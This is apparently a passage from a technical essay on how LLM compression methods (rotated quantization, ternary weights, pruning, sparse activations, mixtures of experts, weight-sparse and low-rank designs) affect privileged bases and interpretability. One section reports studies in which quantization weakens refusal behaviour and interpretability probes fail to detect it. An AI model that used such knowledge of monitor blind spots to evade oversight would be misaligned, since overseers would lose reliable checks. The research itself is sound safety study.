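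The earlier example vector has 999 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and one coordinate equal to 20. The quantization step is 20/7, or about 2.9, so values between −1.43 and 1.43 round to zero, including about 85% of the Gaussian coordinates. The total squared error is about 610, compared with a squared length of about 999 for the Gaussian coordinates.

A random rotation spreads the same squared length of about 1,399 over all 1,000 coordinates, giving them a standard deviation of about 1.18. The largest is typically about 4, so the step falls to about 0.57. Only about 19% of the coordinates round to zero, and the total squared error is about 27. Rotating back after rounding doesn't change this error, because rotations preserve lengths.

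Giving the outlier channel its own scale would also solve the problem, but most hardware does not support a separate scale for each channel (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *SpinQuant*). *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, measures the difficulty by the ratio of a group's largest value to its typical value. With d coordinates, this ratio can be as large as √d, and a random rotation reduces it to the order of √(log d).

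### Keeping the outliers at higher precision

An early solution, *LLM.int8()* (2022), finds the outlier channels while the model runs, keeps them in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8. The method depends on the privileged basis, since it saves memory only if the large values lie in a few channels.

Keeping the exempted channels in high precision is also slow, because the hardware must run a separate multiplication for them. Jokar says this is why most later methods used a different approach. QUIK, a 4-bit method, identifies the channels in advance so that it doesn't have to search for them at run time. Park and colleagues' training recipe prevents the outliers from forming.

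### Rotating before rounding

In exact arithmetic, replacing Wx with (WRᵀ)(Rx) for any rotation R doesn't change the result. After rounding WRᵀ and Rx, the result depends strongly on R.

*QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to weights alone. It draws two random orthogonal matrices U and V, replaces W with UWVᵀ, rounds the result, and later multiplies by Uᵀ and V to return to the original axes. The matrices take almost no storage, since a computer can regenerate them from a random seed. *QuIP* builds each one from two smaller rotations, which reduces the multiplications needed to apply it to 4,096 coordinates from 16.8 million to about 524,000.

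In QuIP, rotation evens out the sizes of the weights, as it did for the activations in the example, and helps the method correct its own rounding errors. QuIP rounds one column of W at a time, where each column holds the weights for one input channel, and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. Adjusting one channel's weights can cancel an error in another's only if the two channels are correlated. Chee and colleagues prove that when all the channels are uncorrelated, compensation gives no advantage in the worst case over rounding each weight up or down at random. A random rotation makes it unlikely that the channels are all uncorrelated. QuIP was the first method to produce usable large language models with 2 bits per weight.

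*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) extends rotation to the activations and the stored keys and values, so that every matrix multiplication can use 4-bit numbers. It first multiplies the normalization gains into the neighbouring weights, then multiplies a single rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. It also adds rotations inside the layers, some of which the model has to compute as it runs.

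| Place | What undoes the rotation | Extra work at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The matrices that read from it | None |
| Attention values, within each head | The layer's output matrix | None |
| Attention values, across heads | The layer's output matrix | Yes |
| Queries and keys, after the rotary embedding | The dot product, in which the two rotations cancel | Yes |
| MLP hidden vector, after the activation function | The matrix that projects it back to the stream | Yes |

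The extra computation is small because the rotations are Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. Multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by one takes about 49,000 additions and subtractions. A Hadamard matrix turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2), which is ideal for rounding. *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) uses this case to motivate the method. But the same matrix also turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (4, 0, 0, 0). Flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates first makes it unlikely that a real activation vector will be concentrated into one coordinate like this.

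Finally, Ashkboos and colleagues round the weights with GPTQ, which also compensates for earlier rounding errors, and round the activations using one scale per token. The table gives the perplexity of two Llama-2 models on Wikipedia text after different methods reduced their weights and activations to 4 bits. SmoothQuant evens out the channels by rescaling each one.

| Method | Channels kept at higher precision | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
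|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | Not applicable | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| SmoothQuant | 0 | 83.12 | 35.88 |
| QUIK | 256 | 8.87 | 7.78 |
| QuaRot | 0 | 6.10 | 5.40 |

The 70-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning and language tasks fell from 77.1 to 76.0, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 69.8 to 65.6. Ashkboos and colleagues also tested a single block of the larger model, which processed prompts up to 3.3 times as fast and needed about a quarter of the memory while generating text.

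### Choosing the rotation

Random rotations that don't change the unrounded model's output can lead to very different accuracy after rounding. Liu and colleagues tried 100 of them on Llama-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and the best gave an average accuracy 13 points higher than the worst on a set of reasoning tasks. Random Hadamard matrices did better, but still differed by up to 6 points. Four-bit rounding therefore gives the residual stream preferred axes, which need not be related to features.

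SpinQuant searches for a good rotation instead of drawing one at random. It holds the weights fixed, measures the quantized model's loss on 800 text samples, and updates the rotation 100 times by

R ← (I − αY/2)⁻¹ (I + αY/2) R

Here α is the step size and Y is a matrix computed from the gradient that satisfies Yᵀ = −Y, which keeps R exactly orthogonal. The learned rotation beat the best of the 100 random ones. With its weights, activations, and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, Llama-2 7B scored 64.0 on the reasoning tasks, compared with 66.9 at full precision. In the unrotated model, the kurtosis of the activations exceeded 200 in many layers, and a random rotation reduced it to about 3.

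Hadamard matrices do not always work better than other rotations. *DFRot* (2024) found that Hadamard matrices and random rotations both greatly improved 8-bit rounding, but Hadamard matrices were clearly better at 4 bits. Tokens with extremely large activations may partly explain this difference. If nearly all of a vector's length lies in one channel, a Hadamard matrix gives it coordinates of almost equal size, which round with little error, while a random rotation gives it coordinates of many different sizes.

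Rotation is also less common in released models than in research. According to Jokar, the largest mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 don't use rotation, and instead give small groups of weights their own scales and keep sensitive matrices at higher precision. Some other developers have released rotated models. Hardware formats can reduce the need for rotation. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from Nvidia, uses a separate scale for each group of 16 numbers, so an outlier worsens the rounding of only the 15 others in its group. The documentation for models released with activations in this format doesn't mention rotation. Floating-point levels are closer together near zero, which makes rotation less useful and can make it harmful.

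### Rotating the key-value cache

While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, so engineers try to store it in 2 or 3 bits per number. Rotation suits the cache because the rotated numbers fit in the same memory layout, as *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization* (2026) notes.

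*TurboQuant* (2025) applies a random rotation that requires no data from the model. After such a rotation, the coordinates of almost any vector follow nearly the same Gaussian distribution, so an engineer can choose the quantization levels in advance. For 3 bits per coordinate, *PolyKV* (2026) lists levels at 0.245, 0.756, 1.344 and 2.152 standard deviations on either side of zero, spaced more closely where values are more common. With these levels, the squared error is about 3% of the vector's squared length.

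At 2 bits, only four levels remain, and evening out the coordinates is often insufficient. *OSCAR* (2026) computes the stored keys as

K̂ = Q(KR)Rᵀ

where K has one row for each token's key and Q is the rounding step. It chooses R from data so that the rounding errors disturb the attention scores as little as possible. *WUSH-KV* (2026) also allows transformations that stretch the space, which no longer preserve lengths but are still invertible. *FlagRot* (2026) instead decides separately for each piece of the cache whether to transform it at all, and this selection improved the results of WUSH-KV and of an earlier rotation method.

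*HyperQuant* (2026), which uses codes of different lengths for different numbers, found that rotation helped at 2 bits per number or more and hurt at about 1.6 or fewer. Jokar's survey gives a likely reason for the reversal. Spreading a vector's length evenly across its coordinates is best when all the numbers share a scale and get the same number of bits. If a code can use more bits for some coordinates than for others, concentrating the length in a few of them can be better. The most compressed caches may therefore keep their original axes or use axes chosen for concentration.

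These changes cost interpretability little, because the axes inside attention heads are largely arbitrary anyway.

### Undoing the rotation

Rounding discards information, but rotation does not. Suppose the quantized model holds Rx + e, where e is the rounding error. An analyst who knows R can multiply by its transpose:

Rᵀ(Rx + e) = x + Rᵀe

The result is the original vector plus an error of the same length as e. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, the outlier comes back as 20, with a typical error of about 0.17 on it and on the ordinary coordinates. Without the rotation, the outlier would be exact but most of the other coordinates would be lost. An analyst can therefore learn more about the original axes from the rotated model. The recovery is not perfect, since errors from earlier layers and rounded weights have also changed x.

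Methods that fold the rotation into the weights may not store it separately. An analyst who has the original model can still recover it by computing the rotation that best maps the original embedding matrix onto the new one. TurboQuant uses a single fixed rotation for all vectors, as *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) notes, so the same inverse rotation works for the whole cache.

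Someone who has only the rotated weights could search for directions along which the activations have unusually heavy tails. This might recover the outlier channels, but the remaining axes would be harder to identify. The loss of the original axes is modest, because probes and sparse autoencoders trained on the rotated activations do not need them.

Rotating the residual stream does not remove the MLP neurons. The rotation in a neuron's input weights cancels the rotation of the stream, so the neuron computes the same value as before, apart from rounding errors. QuaRot also rotates the hidden vector, but only after the activation function and the gate have been applied, while the numbers are still in 16 bits. An analyst can read each neuron just before that rotation, and neuron 500 in the quantized model corresponds to neuron 500 in the original.

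### Training with ternary weights

BitNet and related designs use the coarse grid during training. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and many weights share one scale. A weight therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Multiplying by such a weight requires only adding, subtracting or skipping a number, which suits cheap and fast hardware.

The rounding rule, as *BitHEP* (2025) gives it, is

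θ_q = max(−1, min(1, round(θ/β)))

where β is the average absolute value of the weights. For the weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, −0.6), β is 0.5 and the rounded weights are (1, 0, 1, −1). Rounding to three values would erase most of the small changes that training makes, so the network also keeps a 16-bit "shadow" copy of each weight. *When are 1.58 bits enough?* (2024) describes the procedure. The network computes its output with the ternary weights, estimates gradients for the shadow weights, and updates those. After training, engineers discard the shadow copy.

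This grid is tied to the axes. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) is ternary, but a 45-degree rotation turns the rows into (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which cannot be written as a single scale times entries of −1, 0 and 1. The only rotations that keep every ternary matrix ternary are reorderings and sign flips. The architecture therefore gives the residual stream of such a model a privileged basis, which replacing Adam with Muon would not remove. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) proves a related result for models trained with simulated rounding. AdamW respects no continuous family of linear changes of axes, and a quantizer with one scale per channel respects the reorderings that remain.

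A privileged basis need not be meaningful, because the grid restricts the values of the weights without determining which features the channels carry. If the shadow weights are roughly Gaussian, ternary rounding sets about 31% of them to zero. A neuron that reads from 4,096 channels would then have weights of equal magnitude on about 2,800 of them, and would differ from other neurons only in which channels it skips and which it subtracts. A neuron that read a feature from one channel would need nearly all its weights to be zero. Weight-sparse transformers meet this condition, but ternary rounding does not enforce it.

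Ternary weights do not prevent outlier channels either. *BitNet v2* (2025) trains a model with ternary weights and 8-bit activations, then continues training with 4-bit activations. It makes the lower precision workable by applying a Hadamard matrix to the activations before rounding them, which reduces the number of outlier channels and makes the distribution more like a Gaussian. QuaRot can fold such a rotation into the weights of the residual stream, but here the product would no longer be ternary, so the model must compute the rotation every time it runs. The finished network therefore has two privileged bases, one in which its weights are ternary and another in which it rounds activations. Nobody appears to have compared how interpretable the neurons or channels are in ternary models and in ordinary models of the same quality.

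Some low-precision training methods favor a network's axes less strongly. *TetraJet-v2* (2025), which trains models in NVFP4, applies random sign flips and a Hadamard matrix to both factors of a matrix product during the backward pass, which computes the gradients. These rotations cancel except for their effect on rounding error, so they make the gradients more accurate without changing the network's axes.

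### Whether interpretability results survive quantization

Researchers usually study a model at full precision, but developers often deploy a quantized version. A sparse autoencoder, probe or steering vector from the full-precision model is useful for monitoring the quantized one only if the two models' representations are similar enough.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this for autoencoder features in the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan kept each autoencoder fixed, rounded only the model's weights, and ran the original and rounded models on the same text. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. The table also shows the change in the model's perplexity, where negative numbers mean improvement.

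| Bits per weight | Pythia features surviving | Pythia perplexity | Gemma features surviving | Gemma perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Most features that failed the test at 6 bits were degraded but not lost. None of the Gemma features and only 1% of the Pythia features had a correlation below 0.5. The share that survives also depends on the threshold. At 6 bits, 80% of the Pythia features survived with a threshold of 0.8, and 44% with a threshold of 0.95. Strong features survived much more often than weak ones. When Duan ranked the Gemma features by their highest activation, 92% of the top quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter.

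The results at 8 bits are reassuring, but those at 4 bits probably exaggerate the damage to a well-quantized model. Duan used the simplest rounding method, with one scale per output channel and no error compensation. At 4 bits, this nearly quintupled Pythia's perplexity, whereas QuaRot raised Llama-2 7B's by only 12% despite also rounding the activations. Gemma's perplexity was surprisingly high for a model of its size even before rounding (459, or 46 on longer passages), so the small changes in it are hard to interpret. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a model quantized with rotations. An autoencoder trained on the original model would first need the same rotation, and the smaller rounding errors should then preserve more of its features.

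Single directions seem to be more robust to quantization. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted steering vectors separately from full-precision and quantized versions of the same models. The two sets had cosine similarities of 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 with NF4, a 4-bit format whose levels suit normally distributed weights. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) found that steering methods fitted at full precision still worked on 8-bit and NF4 models. Refitting them on the 8-bit model changed the average push by 2–3%, no more than refitting on the original model did. Refitting on the NF4 model changed it two to four times as much as refitting on the original. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites Chhabra and Khalili's finding that the direction mediating a model's refusal of harmful requests survives 8-bit rounding and AWQ, a common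 method for quantizing weights.

A steering vector averages over many examples and strong activations, which probably explains why it tolerates rounding better than thousands of individual autoencoder features do. But rounding can still cause a large error along such a direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that when the key-value cache was rounded to 3 bits, the error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. Outlier channels had inflated the shared scale in Qwen, making its total rounding error about 4.5 times as large. Outliers on a few axes therefore increased the error along the refusal direction, even though that direction does not depend on the axes.

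*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) looked for quantized models that kept their general quality but became worse at refusing harmful requests. Four standard probes of internal activations could not distinguish these models from the safe ones, so the paper recommends testing behaviour directly. Neurons that probes had linked to safety had more rounding error than others, but this does not show that those neurons caused the change in refusals.

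Quantization seems to change neurons little at the level of whole layers. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found no major change in the number of dead neurons, though the number of neurons with a strong influence on the output changed in opposite directions for smaller and larger models. These counts do not show whether each neuron kept its meaning. One could test that by scoring the same neuron descriptions on the full-precision and quantized versions of a model, or by checking whether a circuit found at full precision still has the same effect after quantization.

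## Pruning, sparse activations and low-rank compression

Quantization keeps every number but stores it with fewer bits. Other compression methods use fewer numbers, and they differ in how much they depend on the axes. Pruning deletes single weights, and sparse layers skip single neurons or groups of neurons. These methods work best when a few coordinates contribute most of the output. Low-rank methods replace a matrix with the product of two narrower ones. They require the matrix or the activations to have only a few strong directions, which can point at any angle and mix the original coordinates.

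| Method | Residual-stream channels | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting single weights | Keep their identity | Keep their identity but read from fewer channels |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Unaffected | Keep their identity, and the savings depend on it |
| Mixture of experts | Unaffected | Each belongs to one expert |
| Rotating the stream and deleting coordinates | Most lose their identity | Keep their identity, with slightly altered inputs |
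| Splitting a weight matrix into narrow factors | Keep their identity | Keep their identity but share a narrow input |

### Deleting single weights

Suppose a neuron has the input weights (3, 0.1). Setting the second weight to zero changes little, because it accounts for only 0.1% of the weight vector's squared length. If the input and the weights are both rotated by 45 degrees, the weights become (2.05, 2.19) and the neuron's output stays the same, but deleting the smaller weight now removes 47% of the squared length.

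Moderate pruning can work even when the axes are not privileged. If a matrix has Gaussian weights, as it roughly would after a random rotation, the smallest 50% of weights make up only 7% of the sum of squared weights, the smallest 70% make up 22%, and the smallest 90% make up 56%. A network that keeps only one weight in ten must therefore concentrate its computation along the axes or lose much of that computation.

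Outlier channels also affect which weights pruning keeps. Wanda, a pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input activations, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. A weight of 0.1 on a channel with typical size 20 scores 2, while a weight of 1 on a channel with typical size 1 scores 1. Rotating the residual stream or training without outliers would make channel sizes more even. The weights Wanda deletes would then be similar to those deleted by plain magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

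Pruning leaves every neuron in place with fewer connections, which might make a network easier to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this by removing 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer trained to classify images, then training it further to recover accuracy. The model ended within a few points of its original accuracy at 70% and about twenty points below it at 90%. A control model received the same additional training without pruning.

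For each of 100 image categories, Zhang searched for the smallest set of internal units, or circuit, that reproduced the model's decisions about that category when all other units were fixed at their average values. In the original model, a circuit contained 15% of the units on average. In the models pruned with Wanda, this share was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher. The pruned models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. Single neurons became slightly worse at separating categories, but the additional training caused this, since the control model declined by the same amount.

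The weights did become more modular, splitting more cleanly into groups with few connections between them, but this structure evidently did not carry over to the model's decisions. Some of the growth in circuit size may come from the method of replacing activations with average values, which pruned models tolerate poorly. When Zhang substituted activations from other images, one of the 90% models no longer had larger circuits than the original, but no setting produced smaller circuits.

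### Layers in which most neurons are silent

A neuron that ReLU sets to zero contributes nothing to the layer's output, so a GPU can skip its output weights. SiLU and GELU return small nonzero numbers instead, so engineers who want to skip neurons in a current model must either retrain it or ignore values below a threshold. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), retraining can reduce quality, and thresholds need calibration on sample data that may not be representative.

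Some developers have gone back to ReLU or its square. *BitSparse* (2026) measured a 162-million-parameter transformer with squared ReLU and found that about half the hidden values were zero at the start of training and 82% soon afterwards. In Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model that combines attention with other kinds of layers, 92.7% were zero, and this share hardly varied between batches of text.

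*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) went further by adding a penalty on the average absolute value of the hidden activations. This penalty depends on the axes. The vectors (5, 0) and (3.54, 3.54) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 5 and 7.07, so the penalty favors concentrating activity in a few neurons.

The models had gated layers with ReLU on the gate and were trained on web text with AdamW. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 neurons per layer, an average of 911 were active on each token without the penalty, and fewer than 30 with the recommended penalty. The model's loss stayed within 2% of the unpenalized model's, and quality began to suffer only when less than 0.5% of the neurons were active.

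They also wrote GPU routines that exploit the zeros. The table compares sparse models that use these routines with ordinary models of the same size. Accuracy is the average over seven reasoning tests.

| Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sparse | Speed when processing text | Speed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
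| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Skipping more than 99% of the neurons makes the model only about 20% faster, partly because it must still compute every gate to determine which neurons are active. The gate matrix accounts for a third of the layer's multiplications. GPUs also process regular blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones.

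These savings require the hidden layer to keep its axes. A rotation would spread the values of 30 active neurons over all 5,632 coordinates, leaving none to skip. QuaRot rotates the hidden vector before rounding, which would have this effect, so engineers cannot use both methods at that point in the network.

Neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter model are active on about 0.5% of tokens on average, close to the 0.44% that Gerasimov and colleagues found for stable autoencoder features in GPT-2. Such rare activation makes these neurons good candidates for having single meanings but doesn't guarantee it. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, rare features were exactly the ones that shared neurons. Cetin and colleagues measured how many neurons each token activated, but didn't test what each neuron represents. They found that predictable text, such as fragments of web addresses, activated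 the fewest neurons, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. They also mention dead neurons as a problem worth fixing in very sparse models.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer saves computation by skipping groups of neurons. Its router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix with one row per expert, converts the scores into weights gᵢ with softmax, and keeps the few experts with the highest weights. The layer's output is the sum of gᵢEᵢ(x) over the chosen experts, where each Eᵢ is a small MLP.

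Mixture-of-experts routing divides the hidden neurons into groups, one per expert. A rotation that mixed neurons from two experts would require both to run whenever either one did. This division would remain even if every expert used an isotropic activation function. Routing does not privilege the residual stream's channels, because the router matrix can absorb any rotation of the stream.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained small artificial models with 100 features and 10 experts. Experts that represented more features without overlap were generally chosen less often overall, but much more often when those features were present. To find out whether language models behave similarly, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared mixtures of experts with ordinary models, 12 models in all. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech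 and types of LaTeX code, and trained classifiers to detect each one from a limited number of neurons. If a classifier detects a concept as well from one neuron as from 64, the concept probably has its own neuron.

Single neurons in experts usually detected concepts better than single neurons in ordinary layers. Neurons in OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did clearly better than those in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The advantage also grew as routing became more selective. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, did better than those in Mixtral, which uses 25%.

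However, the method favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any expert in any layer, and a mixture of experts has many more candidates than an ordinary model has layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 95% of the examples an expert receives are positive for a concept, a classifier that always answers yes would score 0.97 unless the examples are rebalanced. Even with balanced examples, the router has already removed many of the inputs that could reveal a neuron's other meanings. A researcher who knows which expert is running can use that information to interpret a neuron, but the interpretation then depends on both the router and the neuron.

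Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe whole experts from the 20 passages on which each expert contributed most. Another model used the description to pick out text that activated the expert, with scores mostly above 0.8. The descriptions were often narrow. For example, one expert closes LaTeX brackets and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion in *RouterInterp* by examining what determines the router's choices. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and they grouped all the features into about 50 topics by their descriptions. If an expert had one subject, its 20 features should all fall in one topic. Instead, they covered an average of 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 if the features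 had been assigned at random. They argue that combining unrelated subjects in one expert is efficient because those subjects rarely occur together, which is also why features share neurons.

Both studies examined OLMoE, and their results can both be true. An expert could have a clear role when its contributions are largest and still receive many other kinds of tokens. A description based on those contributions can miss the rest of what the expert does, as happens with descriptions of neurons.

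Routing alone is also a poor guide to a text's subject. In Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, two models answering the same mathematics question used experts that overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. Wang and colleagues attribute specialization to the geometry of the residual stream, since a linear router must give similar vectors similar scores. They also found that the vectors of different tokens became more alike with depth in gpt-oss-20b, trained with AdamW, but not in Trinity-Mini, trained with Muon. This fits the more evenly spread activations that Ruan and colleagues found under Muon, although the two models differ in other ways too.

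Engineers can also design the router to make the model easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations. In ordinary mixtures of experts, the evidence supports a modest gain in the readability of neurons, which is a by-product because developers adopt the design for its efficiency.

### Weight-sparse transformers

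In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing almost all weights to zero. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The models began dense and became gradually sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest model, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network, and used RMSNorm so that zero would keep its meaning in the residual stream.

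This constraint ties the computation to the axes much more strongly than Adam or ReLU does. In a Gaussian matrix, the largest 0.1% of entries account for only about 1.3% of the sum of squares, so a network can work under the constraint only if it learns features that a few channels and neurons can represent. The kurtosis of the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser, and individual channels acquired meanings, which outlier channels in ordinary models mostly lack.

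To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss while every other unit stayed at its average value. They then counted the circuit's edges, the nonzero weights connecting its units. When the models had equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models.

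The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. These components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a person could trace them without knowing the task in advance.

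Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because they had not used this failure to find it.

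They chose three circuits that looked simple to study in detail, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit has 283 edges to the rest of the network, and many units in the more complex circuits still had several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights, and reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights, a far larger share than in the dense model Pythia-70M.

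The circuits need careful checking. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiment on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the results on a third were weaker. The search also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, which required the model to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Some units had different meanings in the extracted circuit and in the full model.

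In another test from the post, the full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences whose two characters had the same gender. Many of the extracted circuits failed on nearly all such sentences, so they could not have been using the model's method. The experiments set the removed units to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but possibly less faithful ones. The post attributes the mismatch to the search procedure and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

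OpenAI's researchers estimate that weight-sparse models, though easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser raised its loss but shrank its circuits. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both loss and circuit size, but the researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

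Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units, which work on dense blocks, and about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered weights mostly have to use the slower units. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, and so could keeping two weights in every group of four, a pattern the matrix units support. But the researchers expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, because a chip needs extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so they do not expect to build frontier models this way.

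Researchers have proposed using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation type and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to use the other type of quotation mark. These results are preliminary and cover two tasks.

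A network can have strongly privileged axes without being this inefficient. The sparse activations of Cetin and colleagues tie computation to single neurons, with almost no loss of quality and a gain in speed. The inefficiency comes from forcing nearly all the weights to zero, which also gives meaning to the residual stream's channels. Sparse activations in the MLP layers don't require those channels to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits among the neurons of an ordinary dense model, so part of the benefit may be available without changing training.

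### Rotating the stream and deleting coordinates

*SliceGPT* (2024) compresses a model by deleting whole rows and columns of its matrices, after a rotation that reduces how much is lost by deleting them. If two channels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, deleting either one discards half of the total variance. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces them with their scaled sum and difference, which have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so deleting the difference discards only 5%.

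To compress the whole residual stream, let R be the rotation whose rows are the stream's principal directions, ordered from largest variance to smallest, and let Rₖ be its first k rows. Once the normalization gains have been folded into the neighbouring weights, the compressed model stores Rₖx instead of the residual vector x. A matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRₖᵀ, which has fewer columns, and a matrix W that writes to it becomes RₖW, which has fewer rows. Keeping 3,072 of 4,096 coordinates removes a quarter of every such matrix. The smaller matrices are still dense, so they run at full speed on a GPU.

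The rotation concentrates the activations in as few coordinates as possible, which is the opposite of what the rotation before quantization aims to do. Each new coordinate is a mixture of old ones, so most channels no longer have a coordinate of their own. However, an outlier channel whose variance far exceeds the others' may keep one, because it already lies close to a principal direction.

The neurons keep their positions and activation functions. The input to neuron i is now wᵢRₖᵀRₖx instead of wᵢx, so the neuron loses only the part of its input weights outside the retained directions. An analyst who knows Rₖ can translate probes and steering vectors in the same way, with the same loss.

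Rare features are the most vulnerable to deletion rules based on variance. A feature that occurs on 0.1% of tokens with strength 5 adds only about 0.025 to the variance along its direction, so such a rule may discard much of it even if it is crucial on those tokens. Slicing should also do more damage to models trained with Muon, because Ruan and colleagues found that their activations use more directions than those of Adam models.

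### Low-rank matrices and compressed attention

Low-rank factorization compresses one matrix at a time by writing it as a product,

W ≈ AB

where W has m rows and n columns, A has r columns, and B has r rows. The best approximation, measured by squared error, keeps the r strongest parts of the singular value decomposition. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, and its factors with r = 512 have 4.2 million together.

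The r numbers between the factors have no preferred axes. For any invertible matrix G, replacing A with AG and B with G⁻¹B leaves the product unchanged, so this space can be stretched as well as rotated. If W is the input matrix of an MLP layer, the neurons that receive A's output remain well defined, since the activation function still acts on each one. But every neuron takes its input from the same 512 mixtures of channels. Individual weights in A and B have no stable meaning, so a researcher must multiply the factors to see how a neuron depends on a channel.

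DeepSeek builds a low-rank structure into attention from the start. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, each token's residual-stream vector h is first compressed into a short vector c. Keys and values are then computed from it:

c = W_D h, keys = W_K c, values = W_V c

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains this as splitting the usual projection matrices into two low-rank factors that share the first one. During text generation, the model caches a vector c in place of all its keys and values. For example, with 32 heads of 128 coordinates, a vector c of length 512 would replace 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. The model also caches a small extra key that carries the rotary position embedding.

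The architecture gives c no preferred axes, as with the intermediate vector between any two low-rank factors. An engineer who wants to round c can therefore fold a rotation into W_D, W_K and W_V without adding computation at inference. Because the rotary embedding has its own key, it doesn't single out coordinate pairs in the other keys. Training the factors with Adam could still produce special coordinates in c, by the same mechanism as in the residual stream.

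The residual stream keeps its channels, the MLP layers keep their neurons, and researchers can still compute each head's attention pattern from the reconstructed keys.

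## What an automated search for loss per FLOP would select

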